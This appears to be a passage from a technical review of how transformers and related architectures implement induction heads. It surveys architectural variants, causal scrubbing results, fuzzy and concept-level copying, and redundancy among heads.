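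Olsson and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. In ordinary models with more than one layer, this gap widens abruptly early in training, as the model learns to use earlier text. In ordinary one-layer models, it never widens much. With smeared keys, the gap did widen in a one-layer model, and it widened earlier than usual in deeper ones. This measure includes every use of earlier text, so it isn't a direct test of induction. But smearing the keys changes only what heads can match on, so the result is good evidence that the missing shift had held one-layer models back.

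Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, do the same for values as well as keys. Each head learns four numbers:

$$\hat{K} = \alpha_1 K + \alpha_2\,\text{Shift}(K), \qquad \hat{V} = \beta_1 V + \beta_2\,\text{Shift}(V)$$

Shift moves every key or value one position later in the text. A head produces induction when it uses only shifted keys ($\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$) and only unshifted values ($\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0$). Shifting only the values would not work, because a head that attended to the earlier A would copy the token before it. Shifting values one position earlier would give the right token, but it would also expose the next token to the model during training.

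Xu and colleagues prove that one such head exactly computes an idealized induction function, which weights each earlier token by how well its predecessor matches the current token and slightly favors recent matches. The corresponding construction for a standard transformer only approximates this function. It has two layers and is twice as wide, because its residual stream has to hold the previous token as well as the current one. Xu and colleagues note that they haven't proved that a standard transformer needs the extra width.

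In their main toy experiment, they trained transformers modeled on Meta's Llama on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, arranged so that a repeated token always had the same successor. A one-layer standard model with a width of 1,024 struggled to learn the rule, while a two-layer standard model learned it perfectly. A one-layer model with shifting also learned it perfectly, much faster than the two-layer model and with half as many parameters. Going from two standard layers to four didn't speed up learning.

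Part of the reason may be that Xu and colleagues draw the starting values of $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ at random between 0 and 1, so in a model with many heads, a few will begin close to the induction setting. The modification didn't help models memorize fixed three-token sequences, which suggests that it helps specifically with copying from context. Xu and colleagues also report gains in language models with up to 19 billion parameters, though better language modeling is weak evidence that those models use the shift for induction.

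### Short convolutions and Canon layers

Smearing is the smallest case of a more common component, the short convolution, which replaces the vector at each position with a weighted sum of that vector and the few before it. The number of positions in the sum is its kernel size. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tests a version called a Canon layer, with a kernel size of 4:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{r=0}^{3} w_r \odot h_{t-r}$$

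The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate of a vector has its own weight. A Canon layer can therefore make the previous token prominent in some coordinates and the current token in others, so a later head can tell the two apart. Smeared keys can't do this because they use one weight for the whole vector. The longer reach also lets a head in the first layer match two or three tokens in a row instead of one.

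Allen-Zhu puts Canon layers at four places in each layer of a Llama-style transformer: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the MLP block, and inside it. Together they increase the number of parameters by at most 0.15 percent. After training on a trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.4 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.6 percent without Canon layers. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 53.2 to 56.1 percent. The models with Canon layers also used rotary encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the gain can't be attributed to Canon layers alone. Allen-Zhu limited rotary encoding because earlier experiments suggested that Canon layers do some of the processing of nearby tokens that otherwise depends on position encodings.

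Exam scores don't measure how a model copies, so these results don't establish that Canon layers replace previous-token heads. Allen-Zhu names two much larger open models that have since adopted short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to keys. In both, a head in the first layer could match on the previous token without relying on an earlier head, so a finding about previous-token heads in GPT-2 may not apply to models like these.

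### Induction without position encodings

A model without position encodings can have as many layers as it needs, but no head starts with information about which token is the previous one. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) shows how to build induction in such a model with three layers.

The first layer computes each token's position using the special start token at the beginning of every text. If a head at position $t$ spreads its attention evenly over all $t$ positions so far, the start token gets a weight of $1/t$, which the MLP block can turn into $t$. The residual stream at each position then contains that position's number.

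The second layer is an unusual previous-token head. Its query is the same at every position, and its key at position $i$ is $C \cdot i$, where $C$ is a large constant. Later positions therefore score higher, and the head attends mostly to the latest one available. From position $t$, this is $t-1$, because Wang and Sato assume that a position can't attend to itself. Position $t-2$ gets only $e^{-C}$ times as much weight as $t-1$. With $C = 5$, the previous token gets over 99 percent of the attention. The third layer matches and copies in the ordinary way.

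Standard transformers do let a position attend to itself, and there this head would simply look at the current token. One way to fix this is to have the MLP block also supply an approximation of $i^2$, so that the head can use the score

$$2i(t-1) - i^2,$$

which is highest at $i = t-1$. The attention would still be approximate, because softmax gives every visible position some weight. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer components, list previous-token lookup only for idealized forms of attention that put all the weight on the highest scores.

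This construction shows that a transformer could do induction without position encodings, but not that any trained model does it this way. An accidental finding by Arora and colleagues is consistent with it. When they left position encodings out of two-layer transformers trained to recall pairs of tokens, accuracy fell from 100 to 5.62 percent. The construction needs three layers, which would explain the failure, although a two-layer model might also have failed for other reasons.

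### Where seven architectures store a pair

Two models that copy equally well may form the link between A and B in different places. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, tested this by changing internal states in small trained models. Most of these models are not transformers, but they make a useful contrast because their architectures have different built-in ways of moving information between positions.

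The task is associative recall, in which a model reads a list of pairs and then one token from the list, and has to give that token's partner. After A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, for example, the answer is 3. Arora and colleagues call the first token of each pair the key, the second the value, and the final token the query. These are tokens in the text, not the keys, values and queries inside a head. Each text had 32 pairs, the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, and the models trained on about 100,000 examples. The main models had two layers and widths from 16 to 256.

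The seven architectures included a standard transformer, called Attention in the paper. Most of the others are state space models or their relatives. These models typically process a sequence from left to right and keep a running memory of fixed size, whereas attention compares each position with all the earlier ones. Each layer of Mamba, the best known, has a short convolution followed by a memory of this kind. Based alternates short convolutions with an approximation of attention that takes less computation.

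Arora and colleagues first replaced the relevant key token with a different one, which removed the information needed to answer. They then took the state between the two layers from a run on the original text and inserted it at one position at a time. If inserting it at the value token restores the answer, the first layer must already have moved the key's identity there, as a previous-token head would. If inserting it at the query token works, the first layer has already done something useful at the end of the text, such as finding the answer. If inserting it works only at the key token, the second layer has to do everything.

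The results at width 256 are below. The numbers are the average probability, in percent, that each model gave to the right answer.

| Model | Original text | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
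| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, stayed below 10 percent even on the original text. Attention and Based form the pair at the value token and look it up in the second layer. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, the answer seems to be present at the query token after just one layer. Arora and colleagues at first call this direct retrieval.

The result for Attention is also evidence against pointer arithmetic in these models. In that route, the first layer writes the earlier key's position at the query token, so restoring the query token should have recovered the answer. It had no effect, whereas restoring the value token recovered the answer fully. The models used K-composition even though their absolute position encodings made a pointer possible. This evidence is limited to very small models with one head per layer, which have little capacity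 for a second route alongside the first.

Training one-layer models confirmed that Mamba needs only one layer. One-layer Mamba reached 96.25 percent accuracy, compared with 91.25 percent for the two-layer version. Attention and Based, which had depended on two layers, failed with only one layer.

To find out what Mamba does within that layer, Arora and colleagues varied the kernel size of its short convolution, which is normally 4. Mamba could still do the task with sizes 3 and 2, but failed with size 1 or no convolution. A convolution of size 1 covers only the current token, so Mamba evidently needs at least the previous one too.

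Arora and colleagues then repeated the restoration experiment inside the layers, on the output of the short convolution. In 9 of the 10 Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the key's identity had moved to the next key rather than to the value token or the query token. In A 2 C 3, for example, the convolution brings both A and 2 to C's position, and the memory component can store the pair from there. The tenth model moved the key to the value token, but in its second layer. They therefore revised their description to say that Mamba does meet their criterion for induction, because it forms the association first and retrieves it afterwards, but that both steps happen in one layer. They had missed the intermediate step in their first test because they had looked only between layers.

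Even this location probably isn't fixed. A convolution of size 2 reaches back only one token, so it couldn't carry information from A to C. A Mamba model with that kernel size would presumably have to form the pair at the value token.

### When the partner isn't next to the key

A fixed shift works only if the two tokens of a pair are always the same distance apart, but in ordinary language the distance often varies. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is "John". The model has to connect "John" with "chicken", and it should still do so if the text says "John decided to have chicken", where the words are farther apart.

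They therefore designed a second task, associative treecall. A random grammar generates a string with a hidden tree structure, and the model has to output the parent of a given token, which may be several tokens away. The task needs the same steps as induction, forming an association and looking it up later, though it isn't induction behavior in the narrow sense of predicting B after A.

With their usual components, most architectures kept the approach they had used for adjacent pairs. Attention and Based stored the association at the value token, and Mamba again appeared to retrieve directly. When Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's convolutions, it failed the first task but still learned the second, though less well than with them. At width 256 it scored 93.4 percent on the second task, slightly more than Based with its convolutions intact (92.2 percent). Restoring the value token now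 recovered most of Mamba's performance, so it had switched to a two-layer solution like the transformer's.

Mamba can therefore learn two different arrangements, depending on its components and its training task. A good score would not have shown which one it had learned. The difference in mechanism also did not predict how well a model handled new pairings. On the treecall task, every architecture did worse on the fifth of possible query–answer pairs that were held out of training, but Attention and Mamba generalized better than most of the others despite their different solutions.

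Differences in how models store and look up pairs can still matter on longer texts. A model with a fixed-size memory has to store everything a later query might need before it receives the query. The associative recall test requires little memory, since 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 carry at most 832 bits. Allen-Zhu compared transformers with three fixed-memory architectures on a harder test, in which the model has to retrieve a birth year stated somewhere in 500 tokens of other text. The fixed-memory models matched or beat transformers on an average of 13 standard benchmarks, but each did worse on this test than transformers of the same size.

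### New algorithms or the same steps?

The two-head circuit shifts token identities forward by one position, then matches and copies. Smeared keys and shifted keys do the shift with a learned blend, and a Canon layer can do it with a convolution. The three-layer construction does it with a head, after an earlier layer has worked out the positions. In all of them, a head then matches and copies as before. (Some models have a dedicated output for copying, which replaces the last step instead.)

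Of the three grades of difference, these replacements mostly show a difference of component rather than algorithm. An interchange intervention would show this. If an experimenter edited the keys on X A B Y A so that B's key carried Y's identity and Y's key carried A's, a head with fully shifted keys would copy Y, just as the two-head circuit does when the experimenter swaps the previous-token head's outputs. None of these replacements fetches a position and adds one to it, so pointer arithmetic remains the clearest case of a different algorithm for plain induction.

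The second task of Arora and colleagues more plausibly requires a new algorithm. When the distance between two tokens varies, no fixed shift can connect them, and the model has to work out from the content which tokens belong together. If we also described this as moving an identity, matching and copying, "moving an identity" would cover two quite different computations, and almost any model that stores associations and looks them up would count as using the same algorithm. That description is too coarse to predict, for instance, that Mamba without its convolution fails the first task but passes the second.

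A transformer with short convolutions might also store a pair at the next key, as Mamba does. If a convolution brings A and B to the position after B, and a head attends there and copies B, the model would predict B correctly. But the usual induction score counts only attention to B's own position, so this head would score close to zero, and a search based on attention scores would miss it.

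## Does the two-head circuit explain the induction heads found in trained models?

An ordinary transformer has no smeared keys or short convolutions, so if its induction heads work in the standard way, they need a previous-token head to supply information about which token came before each position. Both kinds of head are easy to find in trained models, but their presence doesn't establish that the link between them accounts for what the induction head does on real text. In the closest test of this, on a very small model, the simple two-head account explained only about a third of what the induction heads contributed.

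### Swapping in another text

Researchers at Redwood Research, the group behind Scherlis's replication, studied a model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no neurons. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. This model doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream, so pointer arithmetic is very unlikely. The remaining question is how fully K-composition describes these heads.

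Their method, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation by replacing internal states that shouldn't matter under that explanation with states from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions shouldn't get worse. The Redwood team paired each text with one other text and took all replacements from that second text. They could also test single connections, for example by changing the input to an induction head's queries while leaving its keys and values alone.

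The texts were web pages, cut to 300 tokens. The team scored only the predictions that followed certain tokens, chosen because induction is useful after them on average. After these tokens, a rule that favors whatever followed the token earlier in the text predicts better than one that uses only general word-pair statistics. The team didn't check whether induction would give the right answer in each case.

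On these predictions, the model's loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on the other text instead, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is therefore what the heads contribute, and the team scored each explanation by how much of the gap it recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

Here $L$ is the loss when the heads get only the information that the explanation treats as important.

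In the simple account, the induction head's query comes directly from the current token's embedding, its keys come only from the previous-token head's copy of the preceding token, and its values come directly from the embedding of the token it copies. The team recovered 51, 79 and 90 percent of the gap when it tested these three claims separately, but only 35 percent when it tested them together. It then loosened the account step by step.

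| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include the average contribution of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

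In every row, the joint figure is within about two points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Three moderate shortfalls can therefore explain the low joint score without any special interaction between queries, keys and values.

The first refinement helped most, raising recovery from 35 to 62 percent. First-layer heads often put much of their attention on the current token, so they add a predictable, transformed version of it to the stream. An induction head can learn to read these additions together with the embedding. The simple test had replaced the additions with those from another text, which left traces of two different tokens in the query. The refinement restored them while still taking the attention patterns from the other text. The head still matches on the identity of one token, but the encoding of that identity is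 more complicated.

The second refinement let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. It added 14 points, perhaps because the heads respond more strongly when two tokens match, as in "X A B" followed later by "X A". The heads might also treat some B's as better candidates than others, regardless of the query. The test did not distinguish between these possibilities.

The remaining refinements concern three first-layer heads that feed the induction heads' queries. They attend to earlier copies of the current token, as the duplicate-token heads in pointer arithmetic would. In this model their only input is token embeddings, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" produces the same output as attending to the current one. The team calculated what the three heads would write if they attended only to the current token, and took the rest of their output from the other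 text. Recovery for the queries fell only from 98 to 97 percent. Finding a duplicate-token head that feeds an induction head's query therefore does not establish pointer arithmetic, because the head may only be supplying another copy of the token's identity.

The 91 percent figure is less informative than the 86 percent figure because it doesn't constrain what the previous-token head and the three copy-attending heads do. Some of the difference between the two figures comes from irregularities in the previous-token head. For example, when "I've" is written with a curly apostrophe, which takes up two tokens, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Handling a short list of such exceptions separately raised recovery from 86 to 89 percent.

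### What a recovery of 35 percent means

Scherlis's replication got similar results with a different test, which replaced an induction head's attention with a rule instead of restricting what the head could read. The rule explained 65 percent of the effect with exact matches alone and about 75 percent with two-token matches added, compared with 62 and 76 percent in the most similar scrubbing tests. Agreement this close is partly luck, because the two tests restrict different things, but both leave about a quarter of the effect unexplained after allowing for longer matches.

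His figure of 99 percent for an idealized previous-token head is compatible with the scrubbing study's 79 percent for keys, because he changed only where that head attended and left the other first-layer heads alone. The scrubbing test also replaced everything else that the keys contained.

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay based on six months of interpretability work at Redwood, argues that the two-head circuit is probably the best short description. Among explanations that use only one path each for queries, keys and values, it likely recovers the most loss. But the circuit is already an incomplete explanation in a two-layer model, so the essay calls it "overly optimistic" to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model from its behavior on repeated random tokens.

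Christopher Olah, who co-wrote the framework paper that introduced induction heads, takes a more favorable view. He thinks most of these heads are "at least primarily induction heads", and that the scrubbing results refine the account of what they do without revealing unrelated behaviors. He concedes that the framework paper misunderstood the heads in its own two-layer models because of a bug in a software library he had written.

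The scrubbing study mostly supports Olah on this point. The improvements came from how the heads encode tokens and how many tokens they match, and none required a new way of finding B. However, the resulting circuit draws on the whole first layer. If the two-head circuit means exactly one previous-token head feeding the keys of one induction head, it doesn't adequately describe even this model.

### How exactly do the heads copy?

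The values recovered 97 percent after the first refinement, which suggests that the copying step is fairly simple. But the copying can't be perfect, as *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* points out for another two-layer model, built by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Each head in that model passes on only 32 numbers, which leaves little room to specify one token out of a whole vocabulary. The stream at B's position must also hold usable versions of both A and B in only 256 numbers.

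One proposed solution is for the previous-token head to write A with its sign reversed, so that B's position holds roughly B − A. The induction head would use this difference to find the match, then copy it to the last position. That position already contains A, so adding B − A would leave B. This algorithm would use the same two heads as the standard circuit but differ from it, because the previous-token head's output would have to pass through the induction head's values as well as its keys.

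The simple scrubbing test removed the first layer's output from the values in Redwood's model, so the 90 percent recovery for values is evidence against subtraction there. For Nanda's model, the essay uses random sequences that contain A B and end in A. It compares the log odds of B at the end of each sequence before and after shuffling everything that precedes the final A. Induction raised the odds for almost all tokens, but by very different amounts. Tokens with output vectors similar to B's also became more likely, with an effect about halfway between the effect on B and that on random tokens.

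The effect fell sharply from B to its nearest neighbor, but only slightly from there to the fifteenth-nearest. Neither subtraction nor a standard circuit with compressed tokens explains this pattern well. So the usual formula, that B follows A whatever A and B are, is an idealization even for random tokens. An account of the two heads that mentions only matching and copying would not predict which tokens a model copies well, though imprecise copying alone isn't evidence of a second mechanism.

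### Longer and partial matches

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise account of matching on several tokens. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and older language models predicted the next token by counting which tokens had followed the same run before. Long runs are more informative but rarer, so those models usually blended counts for long and short runs. The paper shows that an induction circuit can do this blending through its attention weights.

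In their construction, the first layer has $k$ heads. One copies the previous token, the next copies the token two places back, and so on. A single second-layer head then compares the last $k$ tokens of the text with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position. From the last position $t$, its attention to position $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,\mathbf{1}[x_{t-r+1} = x_{j-r}]\Big)$$

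where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't, and $\beta_r$ determines how much a match at that distance counts. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary induction.

Suppose a text contains "X A B" once and "Y A C" five times, and now ends in "X A". A head with $k = 2$ finds one full match, which favors B, and five partial matches, which favor C. With identical wiring, B gets about 99 percent of the attention that the two candidates share if both $\beta$'s are 6, but only 60 percent if both are 2. In the second case, the five partial matches have a combined weight of $5e^2 \approx 37$, compared with $e^4 \approx 55$ for the full match.

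A token at the start of the text can add a second kind of smoothing. If the head always gives that token a fixed weight, and the token contributes equally to every possible continuation, the effect is the same as adding a small constant to every count. This keeps predictions from being overconfident after only one or two matches.

To see whether training finds these solutions, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, some of them standard transformers with an MLP block, on random sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, where each token depended on the two before it. When the right prediction for one pair of tokens revealed nothing about other pairs, models with a start token attended to exact matches and gave the start token a fixed share of their attention, while models without one spread their attention over partial matches. When pairs with the same most recent token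 tended to have similar continuations, the models used partial matches even with a start token, and the trained matrices gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the older token.

In that last setting, a hand-built version with only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, predicted as well as the fully trained models. This is strong evidence that a single mechanism with adjustable settings explains the different strategies, at least in these tiny models. The mechanism uses more than two heads, because each extra token in the match needs its own copying head, but it still marks each position with the tokens just before it, compares those with the current context, and copies. None of this was measured in a large language model, where the vocabulary is far larger and few contexts recur exactly.

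### Choosing among several successors

When A has appeared several times before, an induction head also has to divide its attention among the tokens that followed each occurrence. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth, head 7, also spread its attention over the repetitions, but attended to the tokens around the successor too.

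The same mechanism can produce all of these preferences, because attention scores can include a term that depends on distance as well as a term for the match. In the seventh repetition, each token has six earlier matches. If their match scores are equal and the distance term makes each match score one point higher than the one before it, the latest match gets about 63 percent of the attention that the six share. Reversing the sign of the distance term gives that share to the first match. With no distance term, all six get equal shares.

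Other results from Saanum and Schulz imply that the heads use more than one token of context. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. A head that matched only one token would still have found matches there, since all the same tokens were present, but a head that matched two or more would have found few.

They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each version three times in mixed order. Most heads attended more to successors from earlier copies of the same version, but head 7 attended equally to all versions during the first three phrases and only later attended more to the matching one. Saanum and Schulz suggest that this may reflect an adaptive learning process, possibly driven by prediction errors.

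It is unclear whether matching on longer contexts could explain this delay. If the versions came in an order such as first, second, first, a two-token matcher should already have favored the right version in the third phrase. But if the first three phrases were all different, there was no right version to favor. A head could also respond to a match of five or ten tokens, which takes longer to build up. The study reports only attention patterns, which are good evidence that the heads select tokens differently but weak evidence of how they do it.

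### Matches on rhyme and meaning

In large models, the two occurrences of A don't have to be the same token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Heads in early layers often copied literally. In the middle layers, some heads matched words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same place in two different lists.

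Luger and colleagues' most detailed example is a head that seems to follow rhyme. In one poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. To find out why, they broke the head's attention score and output into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's internal state that tend to correspond to recognizable properties. The most important query-side feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the most important key-side feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound.

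The most important features for the copying step were the same as in literal induction. The rhyme head attends to a line break and promotes a line break as the next token. Its OV part therefore copies normally, and the unusual part is its QK part, which determines where it attends. The head does ordinary induction if A stands for a sound instead of a token.

This favors the view that fuzzy induction is the standard mechanism with a richer matching rule. But the analysis starts from features already present at the line break and doesn't identify which earlier components put them there. A previous-token head might have carried the sound of "dream" forward by one position, or neurons might have combined information from several heads. These would be different circuits feeding the same final match. The attributions also describe how a score breaks down on particular examples. Changing the sound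 feature at the line break would better test whether the head depends on it.

The description can also be applied too broadly. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions, and found that it does something similar in other contexts, such as dialogues between two speakers. It attends to content that the model has marked as relevant, then copies it. Their best guess is that this is one general behavior, though they aren't confident. The head matches and copies as an induction head does, but the match doesn't have to come from whatever preceded the copied token. If we called this induction too, the term would cover a large share of what attention heads do, and we could no longer use it as a reason to look for a record of the preceding token at B's position.

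### Copying words instead of tokens

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) offers the best candidate for a second mechanism. It argues that language models have some heads that copy the next token and others that copy the meaning of the next word. The idea is based on a theory of reading in which people can either sound out a word or recognize it as a whole. Some patients with brain injuries seem to lose the ability to sound out words but still recognize whole ones, including a patient who read "canary" as "parrot".

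To find the two types of head, Feucht and colleagues started with prompts containing the same sequence of random tokens twice. They inserted a multi-token word or name after each copy of the sequence, but cut the prompt off after the first token of the second occurrence. For "waxwing", with the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", the prompt ends in "w" and the right continuation is "ax". They also made a corrupted version with different tokens in the first half, so that there was nothing to copy.

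They then took one head's output from the original prompt, at the position just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. If $c_2$ is the second token of the word, the head's concept-copying score is the average of

$$P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt with the head's output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})$$

over 1,024 names of people, places and other things. The final "w" is present in both prompts, so a head that had merely copied "w" wouldn't raise the probability of "ax". The head must have carried information about more of the word. The token-copying score is similar, but it uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the probability of the first one.

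The two scores identified largely different heads in all four models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). Concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to the first token, "window", and its concept heads attended to the last, "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to collect information about a whole word at its last token.

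Feucht and colleagues next ablated the highest-scoring heads of each type, replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. They gave the models a list of ten words and had them complete a second list with copies, translations, synonyms, antonyms or capitalized versions of those words. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but hardly affected literal copying. With token heads ablated, the model could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate. It could still copy English words after either ablation.

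Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b also began to paraphrase when asked to repeat a sentence. For example, it changed "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines", and it dropped several phrases. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a shorter expression meant to do the same thing.

Another experiment supports the claim that concept heads carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of another group of heads, which carry information about the task, instead changed the output language and left the word's meaning the same.

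These results are good evidence that one model can have two routes to the same behavior. If a text contains "the waxwing" and later "the", a token head can help predict "w" by copying that token, and a concept head can help by copying the idea of a waxwing, which later layers convert into tokens. English copying survives the ablation of either set of heads, which suggests that each route is enough by itself. If these are the only two routes, ablating both sets together should eliminate English copying.

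The routes probably also use different algorithms. To attend to "ane" in "windowpane", a concept head must link the end of the word to whatever came before its beginning. As in the treecall task, a fixed shift isn't enough, because the end of the next word can be one token away or five. Some earlier process must also assemble the word's meaning at its last token. The experiments identify concept heads by their effects and attention, not by the earlier components that supply their input, so the link might still depend on several previous-token heads in a row, each moving information one token further through the word.

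There is also some evidence that the two types of head are variations on one type. In Llama-2-7b, L11H2, the third-ranked token-copying head, also attends to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may simply copy the next unit, whatever its size. When they limited the lists to single-token words, ablation separated the two routes less clearly, as expected, because the first and last tokens of such a word are the same.

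The separation was also clearer in some models than in others. Ablating concept heads did much more damage to tasks involving meaning than to literal ones in all four models. Ablating token heads gave clear results in the two Llama models and OLMo-2-7b, but less clear ones in Pythia-6.9b. Some of OLMo's strongest concept heads scored highly as token copiers earlier in training, a pattern that was also less clear in Pythia. Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion or more for the others, so the two routes may have had less time to separate. Repeating the ablations on a version of OLMo-2-7b saved after 0.3 trillion tokens would help distinguish the effect of training length from other differences between the models.

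## Are the many induction heads in one model copies of each other?

A transformer can show induction behavior with only one induction head. In the replication that Scherlis published with Olsson and colleagues, two-layer models often had a single previous-token head and a single induction head. Larger models have many more. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) scored the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B for prefix matching. About 3 percent scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest score was 0.98.

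Heads can contribute to induction in three ways. They can work in parallel, each adding to B's logit, and are redundant if they take the same steps. They can work in series, like a previous-token head and the induction head that reads its output, which makes them parts of a single mechanism. Or they can predict B through different steps, as token heads and concept heads seem to do. Only this third case would be multiple realization within one model. Removing heads and measuring the loss will show either that all of them matter for induction or that none seems to, which doesn't distinguish the three cases.

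### Why each of four heads can look dispensable

Suppose four identical heads each add 5 to B's logit, in a model with 50,000 tokens whose other logits are all 0.

| Heads left | B's logit | Probability of B | Loss (nats) | Induction gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0% |
| 3 | 15 | 98.5% | 0.015 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 30.6% | 1.18 | 11% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.3% | 5.82 | 54% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.002% | 10.82 | 100% |

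Removing any one head eliminates only 0.1 percent of the gain. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they do all the copying. The heads' effects on the logit add up, but the loss hides them because it barely changes while B is far ahead of the other tokens and rises steeply once that lead shrinks.

Suppose that all four induction heads depend on one previous-token head. Removing that head eliminates 100 percent of the gain, and so does removing the four induction heads. The two losses add up to 200 percent, but removing all five heads eliminates only 100 percent.

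This gives us a rough test for any two groups of heads. If both groups only raise B's logit, and do so in parallel, then removing them together raises the loss by at least as much as the two separate removals combined, because each further drop in the logit raises the loss by at least as much as the last. If the separate increases add up to more than the joint increase, one group probably feeds into the other. The test assumes that the remaining heads' outputs don't change after a removal, which isn't always true.

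*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the two arrangements as logic gates. Heads in series resemble an AND gate, because the output requires all of them, and parallel backups resemble an OR gate, because any one is enough. Damaging one input of an OR gate in a working model has no effect, but repairing one input in a damaged model restores the output. With an AND gate, damaging one input breaks the output, but repairing only one does not restore it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute a share of the output. It proves that both methods reveal every input of an ADDER gate, but only damaging a working model reveals every input of an AND gate, and only repairing a damaged model reveals every input of an OR gate.

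The four heads above are an ADDER in logits, but they look like an OR gate if you remove one head and check whether the model still predicts B.

Automated circuit searches can miss parallel heads for this reason. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built a one-layer toy transformer whose two heads, with outputs $x$ and $y$, feed the OR gate $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 if either head outputs 1. None of the paper's three search methods found both heads. A published circuit that lists one induction head might therefore come from a model that has several.

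### Removing one head, or all but one

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran both kinds of experiment on the same model. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads per layer, on a matching task. The model saw images of two handwritten characters, each followed by one of five labels. It then saw one of them again and had to give that character's label. The trained model was right 99.99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing between the two labels it had seen.

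All eight heads in the second layer came to attend more to the right label than to the wrong one. But when Singh and colleagues removed one head at a time, accuracy hardly changed for most heads. Removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered it by one or two points. They then switched off all but one of the second-layer heads. Head 3 alone reached 98 percent accuracy, and Head 2 alone reached 75 percent, although removing Head 2 had made almost no difference. Without Head 3, the other seven heads together also reached about 98 percent.

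Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive. The two figures of 98 percent don't establish this, because it is hard to tell how contributions combine when accuracy is near its ceiling. Better evidence is that the loss fell at every step when they switched the heads on one by one in order of strength. This happened even when they left Head 3 off throughout.

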